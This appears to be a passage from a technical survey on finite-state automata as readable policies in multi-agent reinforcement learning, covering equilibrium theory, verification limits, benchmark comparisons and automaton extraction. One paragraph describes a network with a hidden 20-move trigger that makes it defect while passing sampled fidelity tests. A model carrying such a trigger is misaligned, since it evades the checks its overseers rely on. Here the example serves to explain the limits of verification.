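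Continuous observations and actions cause a different kind of loss. If a robot arm has six joints and a discretiser sorts each angle into ten ranges, the automaton has a million possible inputs, and with 20 internal states its table has 20 million transitions. Two ranges per joint would cut the inputs to 64, but the machine would have to respond in the same way to angles of 10 and 80 degrees if both fell in one range. Named predicates such as "obstacle within 2 metres" are easier to read, but someone has to choose the threshold, and an automaton that uses 2 metres can't reproduce the boundary of a network that starts to brake at 2.3 metres. Discrete outputs also lose precision. A machine that can steer only by 0 or 10 degrees can't hold an angle of 4 degrees, though it can average 4 by switching between them.

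### Cooperation between bounded players

Restricting agents to small automata can also change which strategies are stable against each other. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, unrestricted players have no reason to cooperate. Defection is better in the last round because no retaliation can follow. Since both players will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, defection is also better in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) states that always defecting is the only Nash equilibrium.

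In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that limited memory can break this chain. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a simple version, in which cooperation becomes an equilibrium again if both players are automata with at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds.

A 200-round game with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects) shows why. If both players use grim trigger, a two-state machine that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, each earns 600. A player could earn 602 by defecting only in round 200, but that takes a machine with at least 200 states. The opponent cooperates in every round, so the machine's input never changes. If the machine returned to an earlier state, it would loop through cooperative states and never defect. A smaller machine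 that defects at all must start earlier. It earns exactly 600 if it starts in round 199, and less if it starts before that.

Tit for tat is too forgiving to serve as the threat here. A machine that cycles through 100 states and defects only in the last would defect against it in rounds 100 and 200. It would lose a net 1 point from the first defection and the retaliation, then gain 2 from the second, for a total of 601.

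Neyman's results also cover machines large enough to count the rounds, so this simple argument can't be the whole explanation. *Computer Science and Game Theory* states the 1985 theorem roughly like this: when two automata with between $n^{1/k}$ and $n^k$ states play an $n$-round match, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than $3 - 1/k$ per round. With $k = 2$, the machines may have up to $n^2$ states, and each player still averages over 2.5. *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) also finds that cooperation needs only some limit on complexity, possibly a very large one. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a very simple neural network. Each kind of machine can play strategies that the other cannot, but cooperation in almost every round is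 an equilibrium if both are simple enough.

All these results assume a cap on memory. Rubinstein instead assumed that players care about payoff first and prefer fewer states when payoffs are equal. This has nearly the opposite effect, because players drop unused threats, as in the earlier case of two tit-for-tat players. If one of two grim-trigger players in an infinitely repeated game switches to "always cooperate", it uses one fewer state and gets the same payoff, but the other player then does better by defecting.

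Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein showed in 1988 that cooperation can nevertheless survive in a Nash equilibrium. Muhammad and Joseph explain how, using a "password" machine, and calculate how large the penalty per state can be. For the payoffs above, a suitable machine has three states, defecting in the first two and cooperating in the third. It returns to the first state after any unexpected move by the opponent. Two copies playing each other defect twice and then cooperate forever.

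Every state is now in use. A smaller machine cannot defect twice and then cooperate in response to the same inputs, so it never completes the password. If each state reduces a player's average payoff per round by $\lambda$, each player earns $3 - 3\lambda$. A player who always defects repeatedly faces the sequence D, D, C and earns $(1+1+5)/3 - \lambda$. The password machine does at least as well as always defecting when $\lambda \le 1/3$. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other pair of machines can sustain mutual cooperation when $\lambda > 1/3$.

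Rubinstein also defined a stricter version of equilibrium, in which players can replace their machines mid-game. Each player would discard the password states once the opening defections are over, because they no longer have a use, so lasting mutual cooperation fails at any positive penalty per state. Players can still take turns defecting, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Each then averages 2.5, and both states of each machine stay in use. This arrangement survives penalties of up to 1 per state, three times the password machine's limit. The outcome also depends on how complexity is measured. Muhammad and Joseph report that when Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram (1990) counted transitions as well as states, the players went back to defecting in every round.

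These theorems describe which strategies are stable, but do not show that reinforcement learning will find them. They also suggest a danger in training agents to be readable. If a designer penalises an automaton for its size, the states that ordinary play never visits can be removed with the least loss of reward. Those may include the states for retaliation that kept the other agents cooperative. Similarly, agents that cooperate because none of them can count to the last round may stop if a larger network replaces one of them.

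### What randomness adds

Adding randomness does not let a finite automaton play the counting strategy without error. If a randomised machine always made the right move, replacing each random choice with any one of its possible outcomes would give a deterministic machine that was also always right, which the proof above rules out. Other strategies do need randomness. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows a deterministic machine with $n$ states can track it with $n$ states of their own and win every round. A one-state machine that plays heads with probability 1/2 each round wins half the rounds on average against any opponent.

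An automaton can randomise its starting state, its actions or its transitions. With unlimited memory, it often makes no difference which of these is randomised. By Kuhn's theorem, a player who never forgets what they have seen or done can produce the same behaviour by picking a complete deterministic strategy at random at the start or by randomising at each decision. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, show that this equivalence does not hold for finite memory.

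Their simplest example is a player who tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between two actions. An automaton with one state and random actions can represent this strategy, but a random choice among finitely many deterministic machines of any size cannot. If the environment gives the machines nothing else to react to, each one produces a single infinite sequence of actions. A random choice among them would therefore give at least one sequence a positive probability, whereas repeated coin tosses give every infinite sequence probability zero.

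A machine that randomises only its actions can imitate one with a random start, but it may need exponentially more states. Suppose a player secretly draws a number from 1 to $n$ at the start, and its later actions gradually reveal which numbers it did not draw. The imitating machine must track the set of numbers still possible. Main and Randour give a game in which this takes at least $2^n - 1$ states, so imitating a ten-state machine with a random start takes at least 1,023.

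A random start combined with random actions allows behaviour that random actions alone cannot produce. For example, suppose a player tosses a coin before the game. On heads it always cooperates, and on tails it tosses again every round to decide whether to defect. To an onlooker who doesn't see the tosses, the chance of a defection is 1/4 in the first round, 1/6 after one cooperation, 1/10 after two and 1/18 after three. This chance never reaches zero, but half the time the player never defects. A finite machine with a fixed start and deterministic transitions has only finitely many action probabilities. If it can defect in every round, the probability of defection has a positive minimum, so the machine is certain to defect eventually.

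An automaton with random transitions and either a random start or random actions can express every behaviour that an automaton with all three can. Main and Randour show that one extra state can replace a random start. Replacing random actions takes more states. For an automaton with 3 memory states in an environment with 25 positions and 4 moves, their construction needs up to 228 states. The results also hold for more than two players and for partial observability, provided that actions are visible.

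Randomness can also reduce the number of states a machine needs. In the example of the friendly or hostile stranger, the 21-state counter chose wrongly in about 1.4 per cent of rounds. If it responds to contrary evidence in its two end states only with probability 1/100, its long-run error rate falls to about 0.07 per cent with no extra states. Random transitions make the machine harder to follow, however, because someone who has watched the whole game may know only the probability that it is in each state. If only the actions are random, they can still tell exactly which state it is in.

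### Checking a machine against a network

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no program can decide, for every automaton and every network in one idealised class, whether the two behave alike. Such a program would settle whether an automaton is faithful to a network. The class consists of recurrent language models, which give a numerical weight to every string of symbols, with a single hidden layer, rational weights, unlimited precision and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The problem is undecidable even when the automaton has only one state.

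The proof uses the fact that such networks can simulate any computer program, and the same idea applies to policies. A network can simulate a program, cooperating while the program runs and defecting once it stops. This network is equivalent to "always cooperate" exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. An algorithm also can't compute a distance between network and automaton in general, since a distance of zero would mean that they were equivalent. Equivalence on strings up to a given length is decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is EXP-hard, so the worst cases take exponential time.

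Marzouk and de la Higuera obtain a more favourable result for consistent models, whose weights are true probabilities that add up to 1 over all strings. For these models, an algorithm can decide whether a network with any computable activation function differs from a probabilistic automaton by more than a chosen threshold on some string. If the threshold is 0.01, the algorithm lists strings until they account for 99 per cent of the probability under each model. Any unlisted string then has a probability of at most 1 per cent under either model, so the two cannot differ on it by more than the threshold. The method may take a very long time. The problem is NP-hard when restricted to strings of bounded length, even for networks with only a few bits of precision, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Such a threshold would also be a weak guarantee for a policy, because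 each long history is so improbable that the models could disagree completely about what follows it. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether exact equivalence is also undecidable for the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent functions, which many recurrent networks use.

Two automata are far easier to compare than two recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that equivalence between two recurrent networks is undecidable. It also states that the time needed to compare two deterministic weighted automata grows with the number of input symbols times the cube of their combined number of states. For two 401-state machines that read two symbols, this takes about a billion elementary steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

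The undecidability results for networks assume unlimited precision, which no real computer has. With fixed precision, a recurrent network is a finite automaton, so one could in principle write out all its states and run the ordinary comparison. With $2^{2048}$ possible states, this is infeasible unless the network uses very few of them. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove that checking whether two transformers of the kind they study are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the transformers. These worst-case results rule out a method that is quick and reliable for every network, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular small network matches its automaton.

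Without a proof, researchers have to estimate fidelity from samples of play, which can miss rare triggers. For example, a network might play tit for tat unless the opponent's first 20 moves follow one particular sequence, after which it always defects. An opponent who moves at random will produce that sequence in about one match in a million, so the two-state tit-for-tat machine would almost certainly get a perfect fidelity score in testing. But it would not show how the network treats an opponent who plays the sequence deliberately. If the policy were itself an automaton, the trigger would be visible in its diagram as a chain of 20 states leading to one that always defects.

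## Controlled comparisons: automata, trees and code against neural networks

A policy that is itself an automaton keeps its triggers in plain view, but few engineers would choose one if it earned much less reward than a network. An early result suggests that it need not, at least in a very small game. In 2017 Marc Harper and colleagues entered automata, lookup tables and neural networks in the same iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament, which they describe in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The tournament had 176 strategies, 200-turn matches and the same payoffs as the earlier examples. The researchers ran it 50,000 times without noise and 50,000 times with 5 per cent noise, where each move had a 1 in 20 chance of flipping to the opposite one. These are mean scores per turn for some of the best performers:

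| Strategy | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2.955 | outside the top 15 |
| 16-state machine | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Five-node network | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Four-state machine | 2.910 | 2.393 |
| Five-node network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS, the best human design | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Without noise, the 16-state machine outscored the five-node network by 0.04 points a turn, or 8 points over a match in which steady cooperation earns 600. Even a four-state machine matched the network. With noise, the network trained with noise outscored the machine trained with noise by 0.02 a turn. Training conditions made a much larger difference, since training the 16-state machine with noise raised its score in the noisy tournament by 0.14 a turn.

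The lookup table chooses its move from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, so it has 64 entries. It ranked first without noise but fell out of the top 15 when noise was added. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds of recent play provide too little information when a defection may be a probe, a retaliation or an accident. Automata and networks could take more of the match into account.

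An evolutionary algorithm trained the strategies for 500 generations. In each generation, it scored 40 candidates over many matches against strategies from a library, kept the best 10, and restored the population to 40 through random changes and combinations of two parents. These changes altered the entries of an automaton's transition and action functions or a network's weights. People set the number of automaton states in advance and picked the networks' 17 input features, which included recent moves, running totals of defections and the round number. The aim was a high average score. Strategies trained instead to spread through a population learned secret handshakes.

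The 50,000 repetitions measure each score precisely, but only for the particular machine or network that training produced, and a second training run might have turned out differently. The trained strategies also played mostly against the opponents they had trained against. The main limitation is the small scale of the comparison. Each player receives one bit of information per round, so a discretiser has no information to discard, and a network with five hidden nodes and hand-picked inputs is unlikely to find a pattern that an automaton would miss. Large networks are most useful where observations are rich, and this tournament can't show how well an automaton would do there.

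Its opponents also stayed fixed, whereas in MARL all the agents learn. In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) let automata evolve against each other. They used stochastic Moore machines, whose transitions are random. Mutations must keep the probabilities of the transitions out of each state adding up to 1. Adding 0.1 to the first of the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and rescaling raises it by only 0.027, while subtracting 0.1 and rescaling lowers it by 0.033. This bias builds up over many generations. Kuan and Salecha instead add an amount to one probability and subtract the same amount from another, which gives (0.8, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.4).

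The experiment ran populations of 20 machines under nine selection schemes, 30 times each. Machines scored 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. In the four schemes where only the highest scorers survived, cooperation emerged consistently, through strategies that punish defection. In four others, where survival was random, cooperation did not dominate. All nine schemes used the same kind of machine, so using automata did not by itself produce cooperation or prevent it.

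### State machines with a teacher

Driving a car involves continuous observations, so the policy needs a discretiser as well as a state machine. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) learn both together in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*. In each internal state, which they call a mode, the agent applies a constant action or a simple control rule. It changes mode when an observation crosses a learned threshold.

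Their main example is a car leaving a tight parking space. The learned machine works like this:

- Drive forward and to the left until the car in front is at most 0.31 away.
- Reverse to the right until the car behind is at most 0.33 away, then go back to the first mode.
- Once the car is far enough out, drive forward and to the right until it is parallel to the lane, and stop.

A tighter space needs more back-and-forth moves, but the same modes cover any number of them.

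Such a machine is easy to read and hard to find. It has few numbers to adjust, and a search that adjusts them directly tends to get stuck. Inala and colleagues therefore train it by imitation, with a teacher that is more flexible than the student:

1. For each of several starting positions, the teacher looks for a sequence of actions that solves the task, each with its own duration. It uses a model of the car's physics. It needs no rule for when to switch actions, because it has a timetable.
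2. The student is the state machine, and it has to reproduce all the sequences. The algorithm estimates which mode each segment belongs to, averages the actions within each mode, and searches for thresholds that would have triggered the switches at the right moments.
3. The teacher plans again. This time it also gets credit for staying close to what the student would do, which steers it away from solutions that the student cannot copy.
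4. The second and third steps repeat.

In an example with two starting positions, the teacher reached the best possible reward of 0 in both of the first two rounds. The student scored −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

Inala and colleagues compared state machines with neural networks on six control tasks, each with a harder test version, such as a narrower parking space or a longer obstacle course. The score was the share of 1,000 attempts that reached the goal safely. State machines with at most four modes succeeded on every test attempt in four tasks and had some collisions in the other two, which involved flying a quadcopter past obstacles. Ordinary networks mostly did well in training but badly on the test versions. On the two tasks where they generalised, they took longer than the state machines to reach the goal. Recurrent networks often did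 poorly even in training.

State machines trained without the teacher also failed in training. They could express the same policies as the successful machines, so the search must have caused the failure.

Some of the advantage may come from the set-up. The teacher had a model of the physics that the networks lacked, although this difference matters less on tasks the networks had already learned almost perfectly. Each method ran five times, and only the run with the best training score counted. The method also suits only small machines. As *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) points out, complexity can grow with the square of the number of states. A machine with four states has 12 possible switches between them, while one with 40 has 1,560.

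### A second look at the networks

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four papers that had found that readable policies handled unfamiliar conditions better than neural networks. Much of the difference disappeared when they changed how the networks were trained.

The first case was a car-racing simulator. In the original experiment, a network lapped its training track in 54 seconds and a readable program took 61, but the network crashed on two unfamiliar tracks that the program finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program generalised because it drove slowly. They halved the weight on forward speed in the reward, and the new networks averaged 77 seconds on the training track. Among the networks that could lap that track, 76 per cent completed one unfamiliar track and 69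 per cent the other. However, the change made training less reliable, and only 13 of 30 runs produced a network that could complete the training track.

The second case was Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. Policies were trained on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and then tested on grids of 100 by 100. In the maze task, a network that saw the whole grid fell from a perfect score to zero. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only the robot's last action and what the programs could sense, which was the cells around the robot. This network scored perfectly on both sizes of maze and in three other tasks. In one of those three, the program from the 2021 paper had dropped from 0.81 to 0.21. Neither approach solved the large version of the fifth task. One action is about the smallest memory a policy automaton could have. The narrow view and tiny memory helped here, and a network can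 have both.

The parking task was harder for both kinds of policy. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 15 networks and used Inala and colleagues' method to train 30 state machines. Two of the machines solved all 100 test positions, and none of the networks did. On average, though, the machines solved 16 per cent and the networks 18 per cent. In training, the machines averaged 26 per cent and the networks 86 per cent. Whether the machines look better therefore depends on whether one compares the best runs or the averages. If 2 runs in 30 give a perfect machine, five runs have about a 29 per cent chance of including at least one. The two perfect machines were also perfect in training, so an engineer who trained many machines could pick them out.

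Rajabpour and colleagues recommend testing on tasks that need data structures such as stacks and queues, which networks struggle to learn. Their example is a maze with few walls, where following a wall no longer works and the agent has to remember where it has been. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on 20-by-20 maps and 0.11 on 100-by-100 maps. A language model, revising Python programs over 21 rounds, wrote a breadth-first search that scored 1.00 on both sizes. That result comes from a single run, and the search examines cells in an order that a walking agent could not follow without jumping across the map.

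The recommendation also favours programs over automata, because a program can use a queue that grows without limit, while a finite automaton has fixed memory. Even on a single 100-by-100 map, an automaton could need up to $2^{10{,}000}$ states to record which of the 10,000 cells it has visited. Automata are therefore a poor choice for the tasks most likely to show a real advantage for readable policies.

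### Decision trees for teams

The re-examination uses only single-agent tasks. For multi-agent tasks, researchers have tried decision trees and code as readable alternatives to automata. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the current observation, such as whether a target is more than a certain distance to the left, and each path through the tests ends in an action.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a team of neural networks and then fits a decision tree to each one. The paper's simpler method, IVIPER, treats the agents separately. A tree plays alongside the other agents' networks, and the network that the tree will replace supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation. A new tree is then trained on those actions, with extra weight on situations where a bad action does the most harm. The weakness of this method is that each tree learns to work with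 neural networks but will be used with other trees.

The full method, MAVIPER, grows the trees together:

1. The current trees play, and the networks supply the actions they would have taken.
2. The algorithm adds one level of questions to the first agent's tree, then one to the second agent's, and so on.
3. Before each addition, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded situation. It discards the situations that too many of the trees would get wrong.
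4. Growth stops at a set depth, at most six levels, and the new trees play the next round.

The third step matters because a good move achieves little if the teammates fail to do their part. A small tree has only a few decision nodes, and this step reserves them for situations in which the team can succeed.

Milani and colleagues tested the trees in three simple two-dimensional games. In the first, two defenders must cover two targets, one real and one a decoy, while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. In the second, three agents must cover three targets without colliding. In the third, two predators chase two faster prey. The baselines were IVIPER, plain imitation of the networks, and trees fitted to estimates of future reward.

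Coordination made the most difference in the first game. Against a neural adversary, neural defenders covered both targets in 90 per cent of episodes. With four-level trees, MAVIPER defenders did so in 76 per cent, IVIPER defenders in 32 per cent, imitators in 26 per cent and the last baseline in none. The trees help to explain the gap between MAVIPER and IVIPER. MAVIPER's two defenders most often divided the work, each tree relying mainly on the position of a different target. Both IVIPER trees relied mainly on the real target, which leaves the decoy open and may also reveal which target is real. Milani and colleagues then trained new neural adversaries to beat each set of defenders, and these adversaries gained least against MAVIPER.

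Small trees can perform worse than neural networks in the adversary's role. A neural adversary reached the real target in 62 per cent of episodes against neural defenders. The three best kinds of tree adversary reached it in 40 to 46 per cent, no better than guessing between two targets. Milani and colleagues think the network picked up information from the defenders' behaviour that the trees were too simple to use.

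When one six-level tree joined an otherwise neural team, it reportedly reached at least 75 per cent of the networks' performance in most settings. When both predators used four-level trees, they touched neural prey 1.37 times per episode, compared with 2.54 for neural predators.

In *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca train decision trees without neural experts. They evolve the questions in each tree, and the agents learn from reward which action to take at the end of each branch. Their game pits 12 agents against 12 opponents on a grid with walls. In seven of ten training runs, the team eliminated every opponent in at least 91 per cent of test episodes. The other three runs reached 79, 63 and 1 per cent. Teams whose members all shared the same questions did much worse, and four of ten such runs never completed the task.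 These scores are hard to interpret because the opponents moved at random and the study included no neural team for comparison.

### Policies written by a language model

Policy-Space Response Oracles is a standard method for finding strategies close to an equilibrium. It keeps a growing set of policies and computes an equilibrium mixture of them. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds it to the set and repeats the process. The training step normally uses deep reinforcement learning.

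*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for that step. The model reads the rules of the game and either the current opponents' source code or a summary of it, then writes a Python program to beat them. In one version, the model can revise a losing program up to ten times. In another, an evolutionary system called AlphaEvolve produces and tests many variants. The whole loop runs 20 times.

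The first game is rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds against 43 hand-written programs, most of which have habits that a clever player can exploit. Hennes and colleagues report the average return against all 43, the loss to the worst opponent, and the difference between the two:

| Method | Average return | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
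| Code, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Neural policies from the same loop | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

The code beats the neural policies by a wide margin, but those policies did worse than a player who picks at random, who would break even on average. The learning method in the last row, which uses no language model, is a stronger baseline. It beats the code on all three measures, though AlphaEvolve's worst-case figure is close. A language model that chooses every move scores slightly higher than the code overall but needs 1,000 calls per match, while a finished program needs none.

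The second game is a miniature form of poker with six cards, played over 100 hands. The AlphaEvolve programs had the best combined score, 44.9. A nearly exact equilibrium strategy for a single hand scored 39.8, and the neural policies scored −45.0. However, the only three opponents were the equilibrium strategy, a player who always calls and a player who folds whenever possible. The programs led because they won an average of 110.3 from the player who always calls, while the equilibrium strategy won 62.1. They won less than the equilibrium strategy from the player who folds.

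The poker program with the highest average return shows the appeal of code. It estimates its chance $e$ of holding the better hand and, from the opponent's past play, the probability $f$ that the opponent will fold to a raise. It then values a raise at

$$f \cdot \text{pot} + (1-f)\,(e \cdot \text{pot if called} - \text{cost}).$$

Suppose the pot is 4, a raise costs 4 and the program has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the opponent calls, the pot grows to 12, and the raise is worth $0.3 \times 12 - 4 = -0.4$. Checking is worth $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. The program can use the same calculation for any fold rate. It checks against an opponent who never folds and bluffs against one who folds 90 per cent of the time, because the raise is then worth about 3.6.

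### What each form makes visible

An automaton cannot contain such a formula. It would need a separate state for every set of past actions that leads to a different estimate of $f$, and a reader inspecting those states might never notice that a single calculation produces them. Code can also name its quantities and repeat a step as often as necessary.

An automaton lists everything the agent can remember, including states that ordinary play never reaches. A program's memory can be much harder to follow. The best rock-paper-scissors program, for example, combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent and gives each one votes in proportion to the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice another's score gets 32 times as many votes. Each predictor is simple to describe, but to work out the next move a reader would have to track tallies that cover the whole match.

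Trees differ from automata mainly in memory, since a tree responds only to its current inputs. If those include both players' last moves, a tree can play tit for tat. It can also play grim trigger, because the player's own last defection implies that the opponent defected earlier. It cannot play the three-state password machine from the previous section, which defects after the first round of mutual defection and cooperates after the second. Rajabpour and colleagues note that a tree could handle the repeated manoeuvres in the parking task if it received the car's last action as an input. The reader would then have to piece the cycle together from separate branches of the tree, whereas the state machine's diagram shows it as a loop.

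Trees handle many inputs better than automata do. An automaton that reads 22 yes-or-no features has about 4.2 million possible inputs in each state, while a tree with six levels needs at most six tests to choose an action. Inala and colleagues' machines gain the same advantage by placing short tests on the transitions instead of listing every input.

Other designs combine these forms. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) puts a readable program inside each mode of a state machine. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), Emunds, Blüml and colleagues argue that readable rules become too complicated when they must choose every small movement in a video game. They use rules only to choose between skills, such as shooting an enemy or surfacing for oxygen, and leave each skill to a neural network. A reader can see why the agent decided to surface but not why it took a particular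 route.

### Scores for reward, assumptions about readability

Small automata can earn as much reward as small networks in a simple repeated game, and machines with a few modes can generalise very well on repetitive control tasks if the search finds them. Trees trained as a team keep much of a neural team's performance, though the loss is sometimes large. None of these studies compares an automaton with a large, well-trained network in a game where all the agents learn, the comparison that would matter most for MARL.

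There is much less evidence on readability, because none of the studies tested whether independent readers could predict what a policy would do. Milani and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because they considered small trees interpretable, but a tree of that depth can have 64 leaves, and a reader has to understand one tree per agent. Rajabpour and colleagues call the readable policies "intuitively" more interpretable. Inala and colleagues went a little further by editing the parking machine by hand. They raised the steering angle in one mode to its maximum and lowered both distance thresholds to 0.1, and the car's path changed accordingly. This shows that the people who built the machine could modify it, which would be very difficult with a network.

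Crespi and colleagues assume that simpler models are easier to interpret, and they explain one tree with 13 questions and 14 actions. They describe its agent as a "wing" that circles above the enemy and supports its allies, but this role is their own interpretation of the movements in the tree. One of the 14 actions came up so rarely in training that they mark it with an asterisk and advise treating it as random. Without the asterisk, a reader could not tell that action from a learned one.

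Hennes and colleagues made interpretability one of their three research questions and answered it by reading the best programs. They treat the comments in the code as part of what makes it readable. But the poker program's opening comment describes a strategy built around a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, and the code has no such parameter. In the rock-paper-scissors program, the component labelled most critical in the comments guesses which of five methods the opponent is using to predict the program's moves. For one of the five, the code looks up past moves in a different format from the one it stored them in, so it finds nothing and makes no prediction. Anyone who reads the code closely can find both mistakes, but a reader who relied on the comments would get a clear but wrong account of how the agents play.

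## Extracting automata from trained neural policies

Inala and colleagues' state machines were easy to read but hard to find without a more flexible teacher. Extraction methods use a trained neural policy as the teacher and search for an automaton that behaves the same way.

### From a network's memory to a table

Koul and colleagues suspected that many recurrent policies use their continuous memory to keep track of a few discrete facts. Their method tries to expose those facts:

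1. Train a recurrent policy. For Atari video games, its memory was a vector of 32 numbers.
2. Record the memory vectors and the features that the network computes from each screen. Some of the recorded play includes random actions 30 per cent of the time, which adds variety.
3. Train two autoencoders, one for the memory vectors and one for the screen features. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here every entry in the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
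4. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code.
5. If the score has dropped, fine-tune the new network to reproduce the original's action probabilities. Koul and colleagues found this more stable than copying only the chosen actions.
6. Run the network again and treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct screen code as an input symbol. Tabulate which state follows each combination of state and symbol.
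7. Merge equivalent states and symbols to get the smallest Moore machine consistent with the table.

The third step needs a small trick. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so a network seldom settles on the middle value. Koul and colleagues use

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which is flat there. An input of 0.7 gives 0.60 under tanh, which rounds to 1, but 0.42 under $\phi$, which rounds to 0. Rounding also blocks the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, so the training algorithm ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments.

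Koul and colleagues first tested the method on problems where they already knew the correct machine. In one test, they trained networks to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. The method found the four-state machine when the memory code had 16 entries, but with eight entries it produced a machine with 115 states and only 96 per cent accuracy. A code that is too coarse can therefore make the machine larger as well as less accurate, and a reader might wrongly attribute the complexity to the policy.

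For Atari, the memory codes had 64 or 128 entries. Even 64 entries allow about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ codes, but the Pong policy used fewer than 400. These are the results for all six games, with ranges where the four combinations of code sizes gave different machines:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Input symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
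| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest perfect Pong machine had three states and ten symbols. The Bowling machines had only one symbol, so their actions could not depend on the screen. They played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious to someone watching the game. The Freeway machine moved up at every step.

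Extraction can lose a rare but necessary action, as it did in Breakout. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The extracted machine never pressed it, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues traced the problem to poor reconstruction of rare situations. An autoencoder trained to minimise average error is penalised little for reconstructing a rare situation badly, even if the rest of the game depends on it.

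Koul and colleagues still needed the neural policy as a guide, because they could not train high-scoring machines of this kind from scratch on Atari. They also did not work out what the symbols in the Atari machines meant.

### What merging can hide

The last step of the method can also mislead, because the table contains only transitions that occurred in recorded play. In one Pong run, the table had 373 states and 372 symbols before merging, or 138,756 possible entries, and repeated play of a deterministic game fills only a small share of them. The merging algorithm may treat a blank entry as whatever value lets two states merge.

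Suppose a policy ignores its observations and repeats the routine "up, up, down". In the recordings, symbol a always appears after the first "up", b after the second and c after "down". The transition table therefore has three states, each with one recorded transition. Two of the states output "up", and no symbol occurs in both, so they can be merged without contradicting the table. The merged machine has two states. It stays on "up" when it reads a, switches to "down" when it reads b, and returns to "up" when it reads c. A reader would conclude that the agent moves down because it observed b, but the policy moves down because it has counted two "up" moves.

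Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found this sort of distortion in real machines. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states before merging, and its next state never depended on the observation. Merging reduced it to 19 states and made the next state depend on the observation in every one of them. In Pong and Bowling, a single merged state could cover screens that looked quite different to a person.

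Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the large machine and shorten only its diagram. They replace a long chain of states without branches with a single arrow labelled with its length, unroll loops that the agent goes through once, and combine parallel arrows. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

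They then ask which parts of the observation matter at a decision point. For two screens $o_1$ and $o_2$ that lead down different branches, their method gives each pixel $i$ a score $S_i$ such that

$$\sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2),$$

where $f$ is one of the features that the discretiser uses to distinguish the screens. In Pong, the highlighted pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles. This looks like sensible play, but the two screens were almost identical. The ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each.

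Danesh and colleagues tested whether such a choice matters by removing one branch at a time, redirecting the machine to the most common remaining branch and measuring its score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. A Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820.

This changes how to interpret the earlier Pong result. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory, because the current symbol always determined the action. Danesh and colleagues found that a Pong policy needed no observations, because a fixed sequence of actions was enough. Both can be true in a deterministic game, where the same screens come up in the same order, so either the screen or the time determines the next move. Neither result shows how the policy would play if the opponent did something new. The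 pruned machine is also a different policy with the same score, so pruning shows that the network made a distinction it didn't need for that score.

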